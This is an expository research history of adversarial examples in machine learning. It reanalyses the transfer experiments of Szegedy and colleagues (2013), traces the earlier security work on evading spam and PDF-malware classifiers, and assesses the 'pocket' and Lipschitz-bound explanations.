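In the first experiment, Szegedy and colleagues altered MNIST training images to fool each of their six models, then tested each set of images on the other five. They counted any wrong answer as an error. The Carnegie Mellon slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, instead describe the test as checking for the target label, which would be much harder to pass. Each column below gives the error of one tested model, and the last row gives its error on unaltered training images.

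| Examples made for | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak decay | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| Linear, strong | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| 100-100-10 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| 200-200-10 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
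| Autoencoder | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Unaltered images | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Examples made for the 200-200-10 network fooled the 100-100-10 network 20.3% of the time. The rate was 6.6% in the other direction. Both networks classified every unaltered training image correctly, so the perturbations must have caused all of these errors.

In all 30 pairings of different models, the adversarial examples caused a higher error rate than random noise of standard deviation 0.1, even though four of the six sets of examples had smaller distortions than that. The Carnegie Mellon slides make a stronger claim, describing the error rates as much higher than those from much bigger noise. Compared with noise of standard deviation 0.3, the adversarial error rate was higher in 23 of the 30 pairings, often by a wide margin, and no higher in the other seven.

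### Subtracting the errors the models already made

Many of the errors in the table were not caused by the perturbations. The linear model with the strongest weight decay misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images. Its error was between 21.1% and 24.8% on four of the five sets made for other models, so those examples hardly affected it. The fifth set, made for the medium linear model, clearly affected it, raising its error to 35.2%.

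Subtracting each model's training error gives a rough measure of what the perturbations added. Here are the averages over the other five models, in order of distortion:

| Examples made for | Distortion | Average error on the other five | After subtracting training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 14.5% | 6.8 points |
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 8.6% | 2.2 points |
| 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 19.8% | 12.1 points |
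| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 16.0% | 8.5 points |
| Linear, medium | 0.1 | 39.1% | 33.4 points |
| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 55.5% | 52.1 points |

The correction matters most for the smaller perturbations. It removes about half the apparent transfer from the 100-100-10 network and about three quarters from the weakly regularized linear model. In 12 of the 30 pairings, the perturbations added less than 5 points.

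Differences of two or three percentage points mean little. Under noise of 0.1, the strongly regularized linear model had an error of 18.3%, below its training error, so the baselines are only approximate. A perturbation can also move a misclassified image into the right class, and subtracting the baseline can't separate these cases from new errors. A cleaner test would use only images that every model classifies correctly before perturbation.

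The rows are also hard to compare because the perturbations differ in size. The two sets of examples that transferred best had the largest distortions. Examples made for the strongly regularized linear model had a distortion of 0.14, more than twice that of the examples made for the 100-100-10 network, so it is less surprising that they fooled that network 48.1% of the time. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, since noise of 0.3 fooled the same network only 5% of the time. The weakly regularized linear model's examples also transferred worst, despite having a slightly larger distortion than those made for the 100-100-10 network.

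Szegedy and colleagues judged the autoencoder model the most resistant to other models' examples, though not immune. It remains the most resistant after the correction, but only by a small margin. On the four sets of examples that came from neither the autoencoder nor the strongly regularized linear model, the autoencoder's average error was 4.3% and the linear model's was 25.7%. After subtraction, the figures are 3.7 and 4.5 percentage points.

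### Two halves of MNIST

All six models had been trained on the same 60,000 images and might have picked up the same weaknesses from them. Szegedy and colleagues therefore split the images into two halves of 30,000 and trained three fully connected networks. They trained two on the first half, one with two hidden layers of 100 units each and the other with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units. They trained the third on the second half, using the same design as the first. They could then compare networks that differed in design, training images or both.

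This time, they altered test images, which none of the networks had seen. This makes the baseline simpler, because all three networks misclassify between 2.0% and 2.1% of the unaltered test images. They tested the smallest perturbations the search could find, with average distortions of about 0.06, and then the same perturbations scaled up to 0.1.

| Examples made for | Tested on | Error at about 0.06 | Error at 0.1 |
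|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half | 123-456-10, first half | 26.2% | 98% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, first half | 6.25% | 96% |
| 100-100-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half | 5.9% | 43% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 100-100-10, first half | 8.2% | 27% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half | 5.1% | 22% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 123-456-10, first half | 8.2% | 50% |
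| Random noise | each of the three | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

At the smaller perturbation size, the 100-100-10 network trained on the second half of the data misclassified 5.9% of the examples made for the one trained on the first half. With random noise of the same size, it misclassified 2.4%. The perturbations raised its error about 4 percentage points above its ordinary test error.

These percentages may come from very few images. Szegedy and colleagues give 31 transfer rates to at least one decimal place, and 28 of them match a whole number of images out of 256, after rounding. Only about a quarter would match by chance. If they used 256 images, the 5.9% rate represents 15 images, about nine more than noise would have fooled, and the true rate could be roughly 3.5% to 9.5%. Even the bottom of that range is above the rate for noise, so the effect is probably real.

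Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples stay hard for a network trained on different images but become considerably less effective. With the smallest perturbations, the loss of effectiveness isn't consistent. The 100-100-10 network trained on the first half of the images misclassified 8.2% of the examples made for the network trained on the second half, but only 6.25% of those made for the other network trained on the first half. The loss is clear at a distortion of 0.1, where examples made for one network fooled another at least 96% of the time if both were trained on the same images, and between 22% and 50% of the time if they were trained on different ones.

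### Scaling the perturbations up

The 2013 paper's strongest evidence of transfer comes from the larger perturbations. For the two 100-100-10 networks trained on different halves of the training data, enlarging the perturbations raised the error from 5.9% to 43%, while noise of 0.1 produced an error of only 2.7%.

The description of the scaling contains two slips. Szegedy and colleagues write that they replaced each adversarial example x′ with

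x + 0.1 (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂.

Dividing a perturbation by its L2 norm gives it a length of 1, so the formula produces an L2 distance of 0.1. Over 784 pixels, this is a distortion of 0.1/28 ≈ 0.0036, about one seventeenth of the original size. To reach a distortion of 0.1, the multiplier would have to be 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. The paper also describes going from 0.06 to 0.1 as an average increase of 40%, but the increase is 67%, and 40% is the decrease from 0.1 to 0.06. The perturbations almost certainly did reach 0.1, because the paper reports that they always fooled the networks they were made for, and they could hardly have done so if the formula had shrunk them seventeenfold.

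A calculation with two linear classifiers suggests why a moderate increase in the size of the perturbation had such a large effect. Suppose an image is a distance d from both classifiers' boundaries, and the shortest routes to the two boundaries differ by an angle θ. Moving the image a distance d straight towards the first boundary brings it only d cos θ closer to the second. A perturbation in the same direction has to be 1/cos θ times as long to reach both. Scaling it from 0.06 to 0.1 would be enough for any angle up to about 53 degrees.

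The 2013 search stops close to the first network's decision boundary, so its examples understate how often a larger perturbation in the same direction would fool another network. In deep networks, however, enlarging the perturbation doesn't always help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, enlarged a perturbation computed for one ImageNet network and found that a second network's label for the same photograph switched between wrong and right several times before staying wrong.

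Transfer was much higher in MNIST experiments with larger perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. Examples made against one member, with each pixel moved by 0.25, gave the whole ensemble an error rate of 87.9%. The error rate was only slightly higher, at 91.1%, for examples made against all twelve together.

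Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, repeated the test with separate training images. They divided 50,000 MNIST digits into five sets of 10,000, trained a convolutional network on each, and allowed each pixel to change by 0.3. At least 49% of the examples made for any one network fooled each of the others. The rate between linear classifiers trained on the same five sets was above 94%. These rates include ordinary errors, but such errors probably account for only a small part of them.

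Liu and colleagues found that transfer between networks also depended on the size of the perturbation when the images were photographs. They used 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly, so any errors came from the changes to the images. Perturbations with a distortion of 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels always fooled the network they were made for, but the other networks still classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. At about 23 grey levels, the other networks classified only 5% to 39% correctly, compared with 67% to 86% for random noise of the same size.

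### What the 2013 evidence covered

Szegedy and colleagues write in their abstract that the perturbations are not a random artefact of learning, and that the same perturbation can make a network trained on a different subset of the data misclassify the same input. The word "can" makes this strictly correct, but the abstract is about deep neural networks in general. The paper gives transfer figures only for linear models, an autoencoder and small fully connected networks on MNIST, and none for AlexNet or QuocNet's car detector. Judging by what Liu and colleagues found at similar distortions, the AlexNet examples, which had a distortion of about 1.7 grey levels, would probably have transferred poorly.

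Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits. Their only claim about convolutional networks was that early, qualitative experiments with AlexNet suggested similar behaviour. They also mentioned consistent results from a wider range of non-convolutional models but did not give the numbers. Their introduction lists networks with different activations (the non-linear functions between layers) among those that share adversarial examples, but all the hidden layers in the published tests used the same activation, the S-shaped sigmoid.

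"Intriguing properties of neural networks" states that a "relatively large fraction" of examples will fool a network trained on a disjoint set. At the smallest distortions, that fraction was 5.1% to 8.2%, including about 2% that the network would have got wrong anyway. The fraction was much larger when the distortions were scaled up to 0.1, but a distortion of that size is about 25 grey levels, which is visible.

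Later work showed that adversarial examples do transfer between large image models, but how often depends heavily on the attack and the models. Liu and colleagues found that when they made examples on a single network to produce a chosen label, another network gave that label at most 5% of the time, even with distortions of about 31 grey levels. Attacking four networks at once, with distortions of about the same size, raised this to between 11% and 46% on a fifth. Methods have improved a great deal since. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made examples on one convolutional network, changing each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. A plain iterative attack fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, only 7.5% of the time. A newer method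 that combines gradients from many transformed copies of the image raised these rates to 98.8% and 90.6%. Defences can greatly reduce transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) reports results for nine attacks limited to 4 grey levels. Examples made on ordinary ImageNet models raised the average error of 68 other ordinary models from 24.2% to 57.4%, but raised that of 17 models built to resist attack only from 28.3% to 30.0%. Making the examples on similarly defended models raised the defended models' error to no more than 32.7% on average.

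## The same attack in computer security research, 2004 to 2014

When Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December 2013, security researchers had spent almost ten years working out how to get inputs past trained classifiers. In what they call an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at test time so that the classifier misjudges it, without touching the training data. The usual targets were spam filters and malware detectors. A spammer can make visible changes to an email as long as it still arrives and sells the product.

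### Cheap disguises for spam

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words. The classifier in the paper was naive Bayes, then the standard spam filter. It gives each word a number, the logarithm of how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate email, and blocks a message if the total is above a threshold. Each change to the message has a cost, and the adversary looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the message below the threshold, which Dalvi and colleagues called the "minimum cost camouflage". The 2013 search for the smallest perturbation that changes a label is the same kind of problem, with pixels in place of words and a deep network in place of a linear filter.

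If the adversary is penalized equally for every added word, its best strategy is to add the words most typical of legitimate email until the message gets through. In a collection with 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94 when they were unaltered and all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each. A filter designed around the adversary's best strategy missed only 93, but its design relied on knowing that strategy exactly.

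The adversary in this game also knew everything about the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) assumed an attacker who can only send messages to a test account and see which ones the filter blocks. The attack starts with a legitimate email that gets through and gradually changes it toward the desired spam. Each step removes one difference between the two messages, or replaces two differences with one, and the attacker keeps the change if the filter still accepts the message. For linear filters based only on which words are present, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message differs from the desired spam by at most twice the minimum number of words needed to get past the filter.

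They tested the attack on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With 23,000 English words to choose from, the attack got past a naive Bayes filter by changing a median of 23 words, which took a median of 261,000 test messages. For a maximum-entropy filter, the medians were 10 words and 119,000 test messages. Using only the 1,000 most common words reduced the test messages to 25,000 and 10,000, but required changing a few more words. The medians exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maximum-entropy runs in which the attack failed to find any word that mattered.

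### Deleted pixels

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, applied worst-case thinking to images. They considered dead camera pixels as well as spammers, and asked how badly a classifier could do if someone set up to K of an input's features to zero. The most harmful deletions are easy to find for a linear classifier, because they are the K features that contribute most to the correct answer. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that tries to leave a wide margin between the classes, to do well even after these deletions.

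Their pictures of MNIST digits look quite different from the adversarial examples of 2013. Deleting the worst 50 pixels made a 5 look like a 3 and a 9 look like a 7, so a person might have made the same mistake as the classifier. Much of the difference is probably because their adversary could only delete pixels, which meant removing parts of strokes, whereas the 2013 search could add faint grey anywhere in the image.

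### A method for interpreting classifiers

An attacker who knows a linear filter's weights knows what to change in any message. Against a non-linear classifier, the attacker needs the input gradient, which differs from one input to the next. Security researchers took the idea of following this gradient from medical research.

Golland (2001), in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers*, had trained a classifier to distinguish schizophrenia patients from healthy people by the shape of the hippocampus, a structure in the brain. The classifier alone couldn't show medical researchers how the two groups' shapes differed, so Golland defined a "discriminative direction" for each example, which moves it towards the other class with as little irrelevant change as possible. This direction is the gradient for linear classifiers and for those with a Gaussian or RBF kernel, which compare an input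 with training examples and give nearby ones more influence. Golland displayed it as a deformation of the hippocampus, with colours showing where the surface would move in or out.

Golland's method, like the pixel maps of Simonyan and colleagues, assumes that changing an input in the direction the classifier responds to will show a person something meaningful about the classes. The evasion attack developed from it does not depend on that assumption.

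### Evasion by gradient descent

Some security researchers thought that non-linear classifiers might resist evasion better than linear ones. In *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, Šrndić and Laskov (2013) tested an SVM with an RBF kernel against the most aggressive evasion attack they could devise, which worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. They suspected that the classifier's non-linear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) reject this explanation because the attack was suited to linear classifiers and gave little evidence of what a better one could do. They recall that reading the result prompted them to try a gradient-based attack.

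Šrndić and Laskov were themselves among the co-authors of the resulting paper. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, presented the attack at ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, in September 2013, and named Golland's method as their inspiration. Let g(x) be a score that is positive for inputs the classifier considers malicious and negative for those it considers legitimate. Starting from a malicious sample x⁰, the attacker tries to

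minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d is a measure of distance that suits the application and d_max is the largest change allowed. The 2013 search of Szegedy and colleagues looks for the smallest change that produces a given label. This attack fixes the size of the change and makes the classifier as wrong as possible within it. Biggio and colleagues argue that a sample just across the boundary is a poor choice for an attacker, since the defender could catch it by moving the threshold slightly.

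Biggio and colleagues solved the problem with projected gradient descent. The program computes the gradient at the current x and takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers the score. If the step goes beyond d_max, the program moves x back to the edge of the allowed region. It repeats this until the score stops falling. They also mentioned that L-BFGS could solve the problem and that a box constraint could be added. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" made both familiar three months later.

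The score can mislead the attacker in regions with little training data. Training barely constrains g there, so the search may stop at a low point where the score is still positive. An attacker working from an imperfect copy of the classifier has the further problem that the copy and the original may disagree in such regions. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate samples:

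minimize g(x) − (λ/n) Σ_i k((x − x_i)/h) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here x₁ to x_n are legitimate samples, and k is a function that decreases as x gets further from x_i. The constant h sets how quickly k decreases, and λ sets the weight of the term. The sum estimates how densely legitimate samples occur around x. Biggio and colleagues call it the "mimicry" term, after attacks that disguise malicious network traffic as normal traffic. It draws the search towards regions where the classifier has seen many legitimate samples and where a low score is more trustworthy, but the route is less direct and may require more changes.

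The paper considers two kinds of attacker. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the trained classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of classifier, but has neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker collects other samples from the same source, labels them with the target classifier, and trains a surrogate model on those labels. The attacker then uses the surrogate's gradient to create examples, hoping they will transfer to the target.

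### Handwritten digits and PDF files

Biggio and colleagues first demonstrated the attack on MNIST, assuming that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. They trained a linear SVM on 100 digits to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 that it classified correctly, in steps of 10 grey levels. They limited the L1 norm of the change, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels, to 5,000 grey levels. This averages 6.4 grey levels per pixel, but the same total could produce a distortion from 0.025, if spread evenly over the image, to about 0.16, if concentrated in 20 pixels. Szegedy and colleagues measured a distortion of 0.062 for their weakly regularized linear classifier, which is within this range, so the limit doesn't show which group's changes were smaller.

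Without the mimicry term, the SVM soon classified the altered 3 as a 7, though it looked only slightly like one. With the term, the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The first result goes against the assumption behind Golland's method, because following the gradient took the image across the boundary without making it look much like the other class.

The main experiment was on malicious PDF files. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file's internal structure. Removing an embedded object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy because the format lets a new version of a document extend the old one. So Biggio and colleagues let the attack raise keyword counts but never lower them, and d_max became the limit on how many keywords it could add. They randomly split 500 malicious and 500 benign files into equal training and test sets, and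 averaged the results over five such splits. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of benign files.

The attack almost always evaded the linear SVMs after adding 5 to 10 keywords, regardless of regularization strength. A linear classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so the attack keeps adding the keyword whose weight most favors a "legitimate" classification until its count reaches the cap of 100, and then moves to the next. That keyword was usually /Linearized, which is found mostly in legitimate files. A few extra copies of one keyword were therefore often enough. SVMs with an RBF kernel were somewhat harder to evade.

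An attacker with limited knowledge trained surrogate models on only 100 samples, a fifth as many as in the target's training set. Examples made on these surrogates evaded the target only slightly less often than examples made on the target itself. Training the surrogates on the true labels instead of the target's labels gave similar results, because the targets classified almost all of these samples correctly.

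These experiments altered lists of keyword counts, which is easier than producing a working malicious file. Biggio and colleagues considered it straightforward to turn the altered counts back into a working PDF, but warned that this step can be hard for other features, such as those based on short byte sequences.

### Why the neural networks looked robust

Without the mimicry term, neural networks seemed much more robust than SVMs. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the networks' output, where the gradient is close to zero. Their networks had one hidden layer and turned a final value h into a score with the sigmoid function, g = 1/(1 + e^(−h)). By the chain rule, the gradient of g contains the factor g(1 − g). If h is 10, the score is about 0.99995 and the factor is about 0.000045, so even a change to the file that helps the attacker barely moves the score. For most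 malicious files the search stopped after a few steps, and for many it could not start.

A flat score gives the search no useful direction, even if the boundary is close and a successful change exists. The mimicry term gave the search a direction, and the attack then evaded the networks much more often, whether the attacker's knowledge was perfect or limited. The networks had seemed robust mostly because the first attack failed to find changes that worked.

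The loss that Szegedy and colleagues used would have avoided part of this problem. For a network with this sigmoid output, the cross-entropy loss for the label "legitimate" is −log(1 − g), and its derivative with respect to h is g. When the network scores a file as almost certainly malicious, this derivative is close to 1, so the final sigmoid no longer shrinks the slope. Hidden units with nearly flat outputs could still slow the search.

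SVMs can produce the same illusion. In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) trained two RBF classifiers on a small two-dimensional dataset, giving the second a much narrower kernel. Both classified every test point correctly. Gradient descent easily moved two starting points across the first classifier's boundary, but against the second, the points either moved away from the boundary or took far more steps to reach it. Han and Rubinstein recommend narrower kernels as a defence against gradient descent, but a different attack may not get stuck in the same places.

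### An attack on a deployed detector

In May 2014, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) reported attacks on PDFrate, a deployed detector of malicious PDFs. Šrndić and Laskov noted that outsiders can learn a good deal about such a system from various sources, and they classified attacks by what the attacker knows. Even simple attacks substantially lowered PDFrate's scores and its accuracy. PDFrate's designers had proposed a defence, but it worked only against the exact attack they had anticipated.

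According to Biggio and Roli, this work used the 2013 gradient attack to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable, contrary to what Šrndić and Laskov had supposed a year earlier.

### The two papers of 2013

The security paper and the deep-learning paper both used gradients to change an input until a classifier mislabeled it, but for different reasons.

| | Biggio and colleagues, September 2013 | Szegedy and colleagues, December 2013 |
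|---|---|---|
| Goal | Test how secure a classifier is | Investigate odd properties of neural networks |
| Search | Lowest "malicious" score within a fixed distance | Smallest change that produces a chosen label |
| Other constraints | Pixels stay between 0 and 1; keyword counts can only rise | Pixels stay between 0 and 1 |
| Models | Linear and RBF SVMs, networks with one hidden layer | Linear classifiers, small networks, AlexNet, a car detector built on QuocNet |
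| Visibility of the change | Visible on digits; unimportant for PDFs | Visible on digits; hard to see in photographs |
| Attacker's knowledge | Complete, or limited to the features, the type of model and 100 samples | Complete for the network under attack |
| Evidence of transfer | From surrogates of the same type to PDF detectors | Between different MNIST models, and between networks trained on separate images |

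Biggio and Roli call the two discoveries parallel and note that the two groups started from different premises. Their own group wanted to evade detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues were trying to see what deep networks had learned and expected to find large, meaningful changes.

### The question of priority

*Wild Patterns* disputes the common view that research on adversarial examples began in 2014. Biggio and Roli trace the field to the spam-filter papers of 2004 and 2005, and mention even earlier work in which fake fingerprints fooled identity checks. They argue that deep-learning researchers later rediscovered several ideas from security, including surrogate models and projected gradient attacks. They also say that later adversarial training is not very different from Dalvi and colleagues' filter, which took the adversary's changes into account.

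Their timeline dates papers by peer-reviewed publication, which puts the two papers in different years, although they became public about three months apart. Szegedy may have found the effect as early as 2011, but Biggio and colleagues were the first to publish the use of gradients to evade SVMs and neural networks.

They arguably also gave the first evidence of transfer, since they trained their surrogate and target classifiers on different files. The paper's MNIST experiment attacked a linear SVM, and its non-linear results were all for PDF files, so *Wild Patterns* overstates the results when it credits the paper with the first adversarial examples on MNIST against non-linear classifiers.

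The deep-learning paper added findings that nobody could have inferred from the security work. A detector that counts keywords relies on a crude summary of a file, so it is not very surprising that extra keywords can mislead it. AlexNet worked from the pixels themselves, yet it failed on photographs that looked unchanged. This contradicted the expectation that tiny changes to an input would not change its classification, which few people had held about spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues also compared their perturbations with random noise, and they found transfer between networks of different designs, whereas each of the PDF surrogates was the same type of model as its target.

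Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be as small as possible. To test security, they would let the attacker change the input as much as a set limit allows, and record how the error grows as that limit rises. That is sensible for a malware detector, but the smallest successful change is the better measure of whether the smoothness assumption holds for a classifier. Interest in small changes also predates deep learning, since Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek had both looked for the smallest change that would evade a classifier.

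Biggio and colleagues published too early to cite Szegedy and colleagues, who cited none of the evasion research. The two literatures began to merge around 2016, when Goodfellow wrote *Transferability in Machine Learning* with Papernot and McDaniel, who worked in computer security. That paper tested transfer among deep networks, SVMs, decision trees and other kinds of classifier. A year later, Han and Rubinstein reviewed both lines of work together as evasion attacks. But Biggio and Roli were still finding new papers, some of them on computer security, that dated the start of this research to 2014.

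## The first explanation: rare pockets and unstable layers

The 100-100-10 network misclassified only 1.64% of the MNIST test digits, yet for every training digit, the 2013 search found a very similar image that the network misclassified. Szegedy and colleagues thought it seemed contradictory that a network could generalize well but fail on images that look the same as the ones it gets right. They offered a guess about where adversarial examples lie among all possible images, and calculated how much each layer of a network can amplify a small change.

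### Rare, but close to everything

Szegedy and colleagues proposed a possible explanation, which this report calls the pocket hypothesis, that adversarial examples are extremely improbable but dense, like the rational numbers. A test set would almost never contain one, yet one would lie near virtually every test image. The researchers wrote that they lacked a deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur, and left the question to later research.

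The rational numbers are the fractions, such as 1/2 and 3/7. There is a fraction between any two numbers on a line, however close, but the fractions take up no length. To show this, we can list the fractions between 0 and 1 in order of their denominators and cover the first with an interval of length 0.0005, the second with an interval half as long, and so on. Every fraction lies inside an interval, and the lengths add up to 0.001. Starting with a shorter interval makes the total as small as we like, so a number picked at random between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being a fraction.

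A classifier of real numbers that failed only on fractions would have zero test error, yet there would be failures arbitrarily close to every input. Martin Azizyan made much the same point in November 2014, when Cosma Shalizi presented the 2013 paper to the reading group at Carnegie Mellon. According to his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Shalizi agreed but suggested it would be hard to prove that adversarial images of, say, dogs form a countable dense set.

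These networks' scores vary continuously with the image, so there are no adversarial examples within some small distance of any image a network classifies correctly. The comparison with fractions therefore can't be literally true, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number.

In a looser version, "near" means within a fixed small distance. If a strip one millionth wide is marked at every thousandth of the line from 0 to 1, the strips cover about a thousandth of the line, and no point is more than 0.0005 from the middle of one. In the plane, a similar grid of tiny squares covers about a millionth of the area. Each further dimension divides the marked share by another thousand, while the distance to the nearest mark grows only with the square root of the number of dimensions. For images of 784 pixels, the marked share is 1 in 10²³⁵², but every image is within a distortion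 of 0.0005 of a marked one. A set can therefore be far too rare for any test to find and still be very close to every image.

Elsewhere, the 2013 paper makes a weaker claim, that adversarial examples form low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an image. The noise experiments support the claim that they are hard to find, since noise almost twice as large as the perturbations caused no errors in the 100-100-10 network. But they don't show that the regions of error are small, because random noise can also miss a vast region. In the linear classifier solved by hand earlier, the boundary is flat, at an L2 distance of 1.07 from the image, and everything beyond it gets the wrong label. Random noise of the same length spreads over 784 directions, so typically only about 1/28 of its length points towards or away from the boundary, and the chance that it crosses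 is less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰.

One of the paper's results also counts against very small pockets. Enlarging the perturbations from a distortion of about 0.06 to 0.1 moved the images well past the points the search had found, but the networks still misclassified all of them. If the pockets had been tiny, many of the enlarged perturbations should have overshot them. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the comparison with the rational numbers, arguing that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches.

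### How much each layer can amplify a change

The pocket hypothesis doesn't explain how a change too small to see can have a large effect on the output. Szegedy and colleagues approached this by calculating a Lipschitz bound for each layer, an upper limit on how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. If φ is the function that a layer computes, L is a Lipschitz bound when

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖

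for every input x and every change r.

Most layers first compute Wx + b, where x is the input, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Changing the input by r changes this result by Wr. The length of Wr is at most the length of r multiplied by the largest singular value of W, so that singular value serves as the bound. For convolutional layers, Szegedy and colleagues computed it from the Fourier transform of the filters.

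AlexNet's layers then apply a rectifier, which replaces negative values with zero. This can bring two values closer together but can't move them apart. For example, 3 and −1 differ by 4 before the rectifier and by 3 after it. Some layers also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block of neighbouring outputs. Szegedy and colleagues argued that this doesn't increase distances either. That is true when the blocks don't overlap, but AlexNet's do. One value can be the largest in up to four blocks, so each of the network's three pooling steps could as much as double a distance.

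The bounds multiply from layer to layer. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can enlarge it at most sixfold. The 2013 paper lists these bounds for AlexNet:

| Layer | Bound | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
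| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The total is about 793,000, before counting the layers that normalize activity. Allowing for the overlapping pools could raise it to about 6.3 million.

### What a large bound does and doesn't prove

A small bound would have ruled out adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known bounds, give the distance within which the predicted class can't change as

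(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L).

The factor √2 allows for the highest score falling while the other rises. If AlexNet's top score led by 10, a bound of 793,000 would guarantee that the label stays the same only within an L2 distance of about 0.000009. Changing one pixel value by one grey level moves the image at least 400 times as far. The perturbations that fooled AlexNet had an L2 distance of about 2.5, so the bound does not rule them out.

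Large upper bounds allow for adversarial examples but aren't evidence that they exist, as Szegedy and colleagues emphasized. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a change in its input by at most a factor of 10, so the product of the bounds is 100, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged. The product is accurate only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Brau and colleagues write that the large bounds explain why nearly identical images can get very different scores, but an upper bound can't show this.

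The overestimate tends to grow with depth. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) trained small networks with two inputs so they could search a fine grid of inputs for the greatest amplification. For a four-layer network, the product of the layer bounds was 33 and the grid search found 6.6. For a ten-layer network, the figures were 19,248 and 17.1. They also proved that calculating the exact value is NP-hard even for two-layer networks. For AlexNet, with different weights from those used in 2013, they obtained a product of 36.2 million. A more refined method reduced this to about 5.45 million, but they could not say how close either figure was to the true value.

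### Early objections

Shalizi found the layer analysis "not very persuasive" as an answer. He objected that Szegedy and colleagues had only an upper bound, and that a Lipschitz constant is a global property. It covers every possible input, including static that no camera would record, but adversarial examples depend on how a network behaves near real photographs.

Measurements on AlexNet later supported this objection but also showed that the network is unstable near photographs. In *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zou, Balan and Singh (2018) studied only the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet. Multiplying the layer bounds gave a global bound of about 2,510. They also calculated the greatest amplification of a very small change at each of 500 ImageNet photographs, and the highest value was 1.44. The global bound was therefore about 1,700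 times the highest amplification they found near these photographs.

For a million random pairs of photographs, however, the outputs never differed by more than 0.0073 times the difference between the images. AlexNet can therefore amplify a tiny, well-chosen change to a photograph about 200 times as much as the difference between two photographs. When Zou and colleagues moved 50 photographs in the directions AlexNet amplified most, the label changed at L2 distances on the order of 1,000 grey levels, a distortion of roughly 0.01. These directions worked better than most random ones. Instability near real images is therefore a reasonable partial explanation, but the product of the layer bounds is a poor measure of it.

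Neither part of the 2013 answer explains transfer. Szegedy and colleagues admitted this about the layer analysis. A Lipschitz bound is a single number that doesn't specify a direction, so two networks could both be very sensitive, but to completely different changes. The pocket hypothesis also doesn't explain why separately trained networks would have their pockets in the same places.

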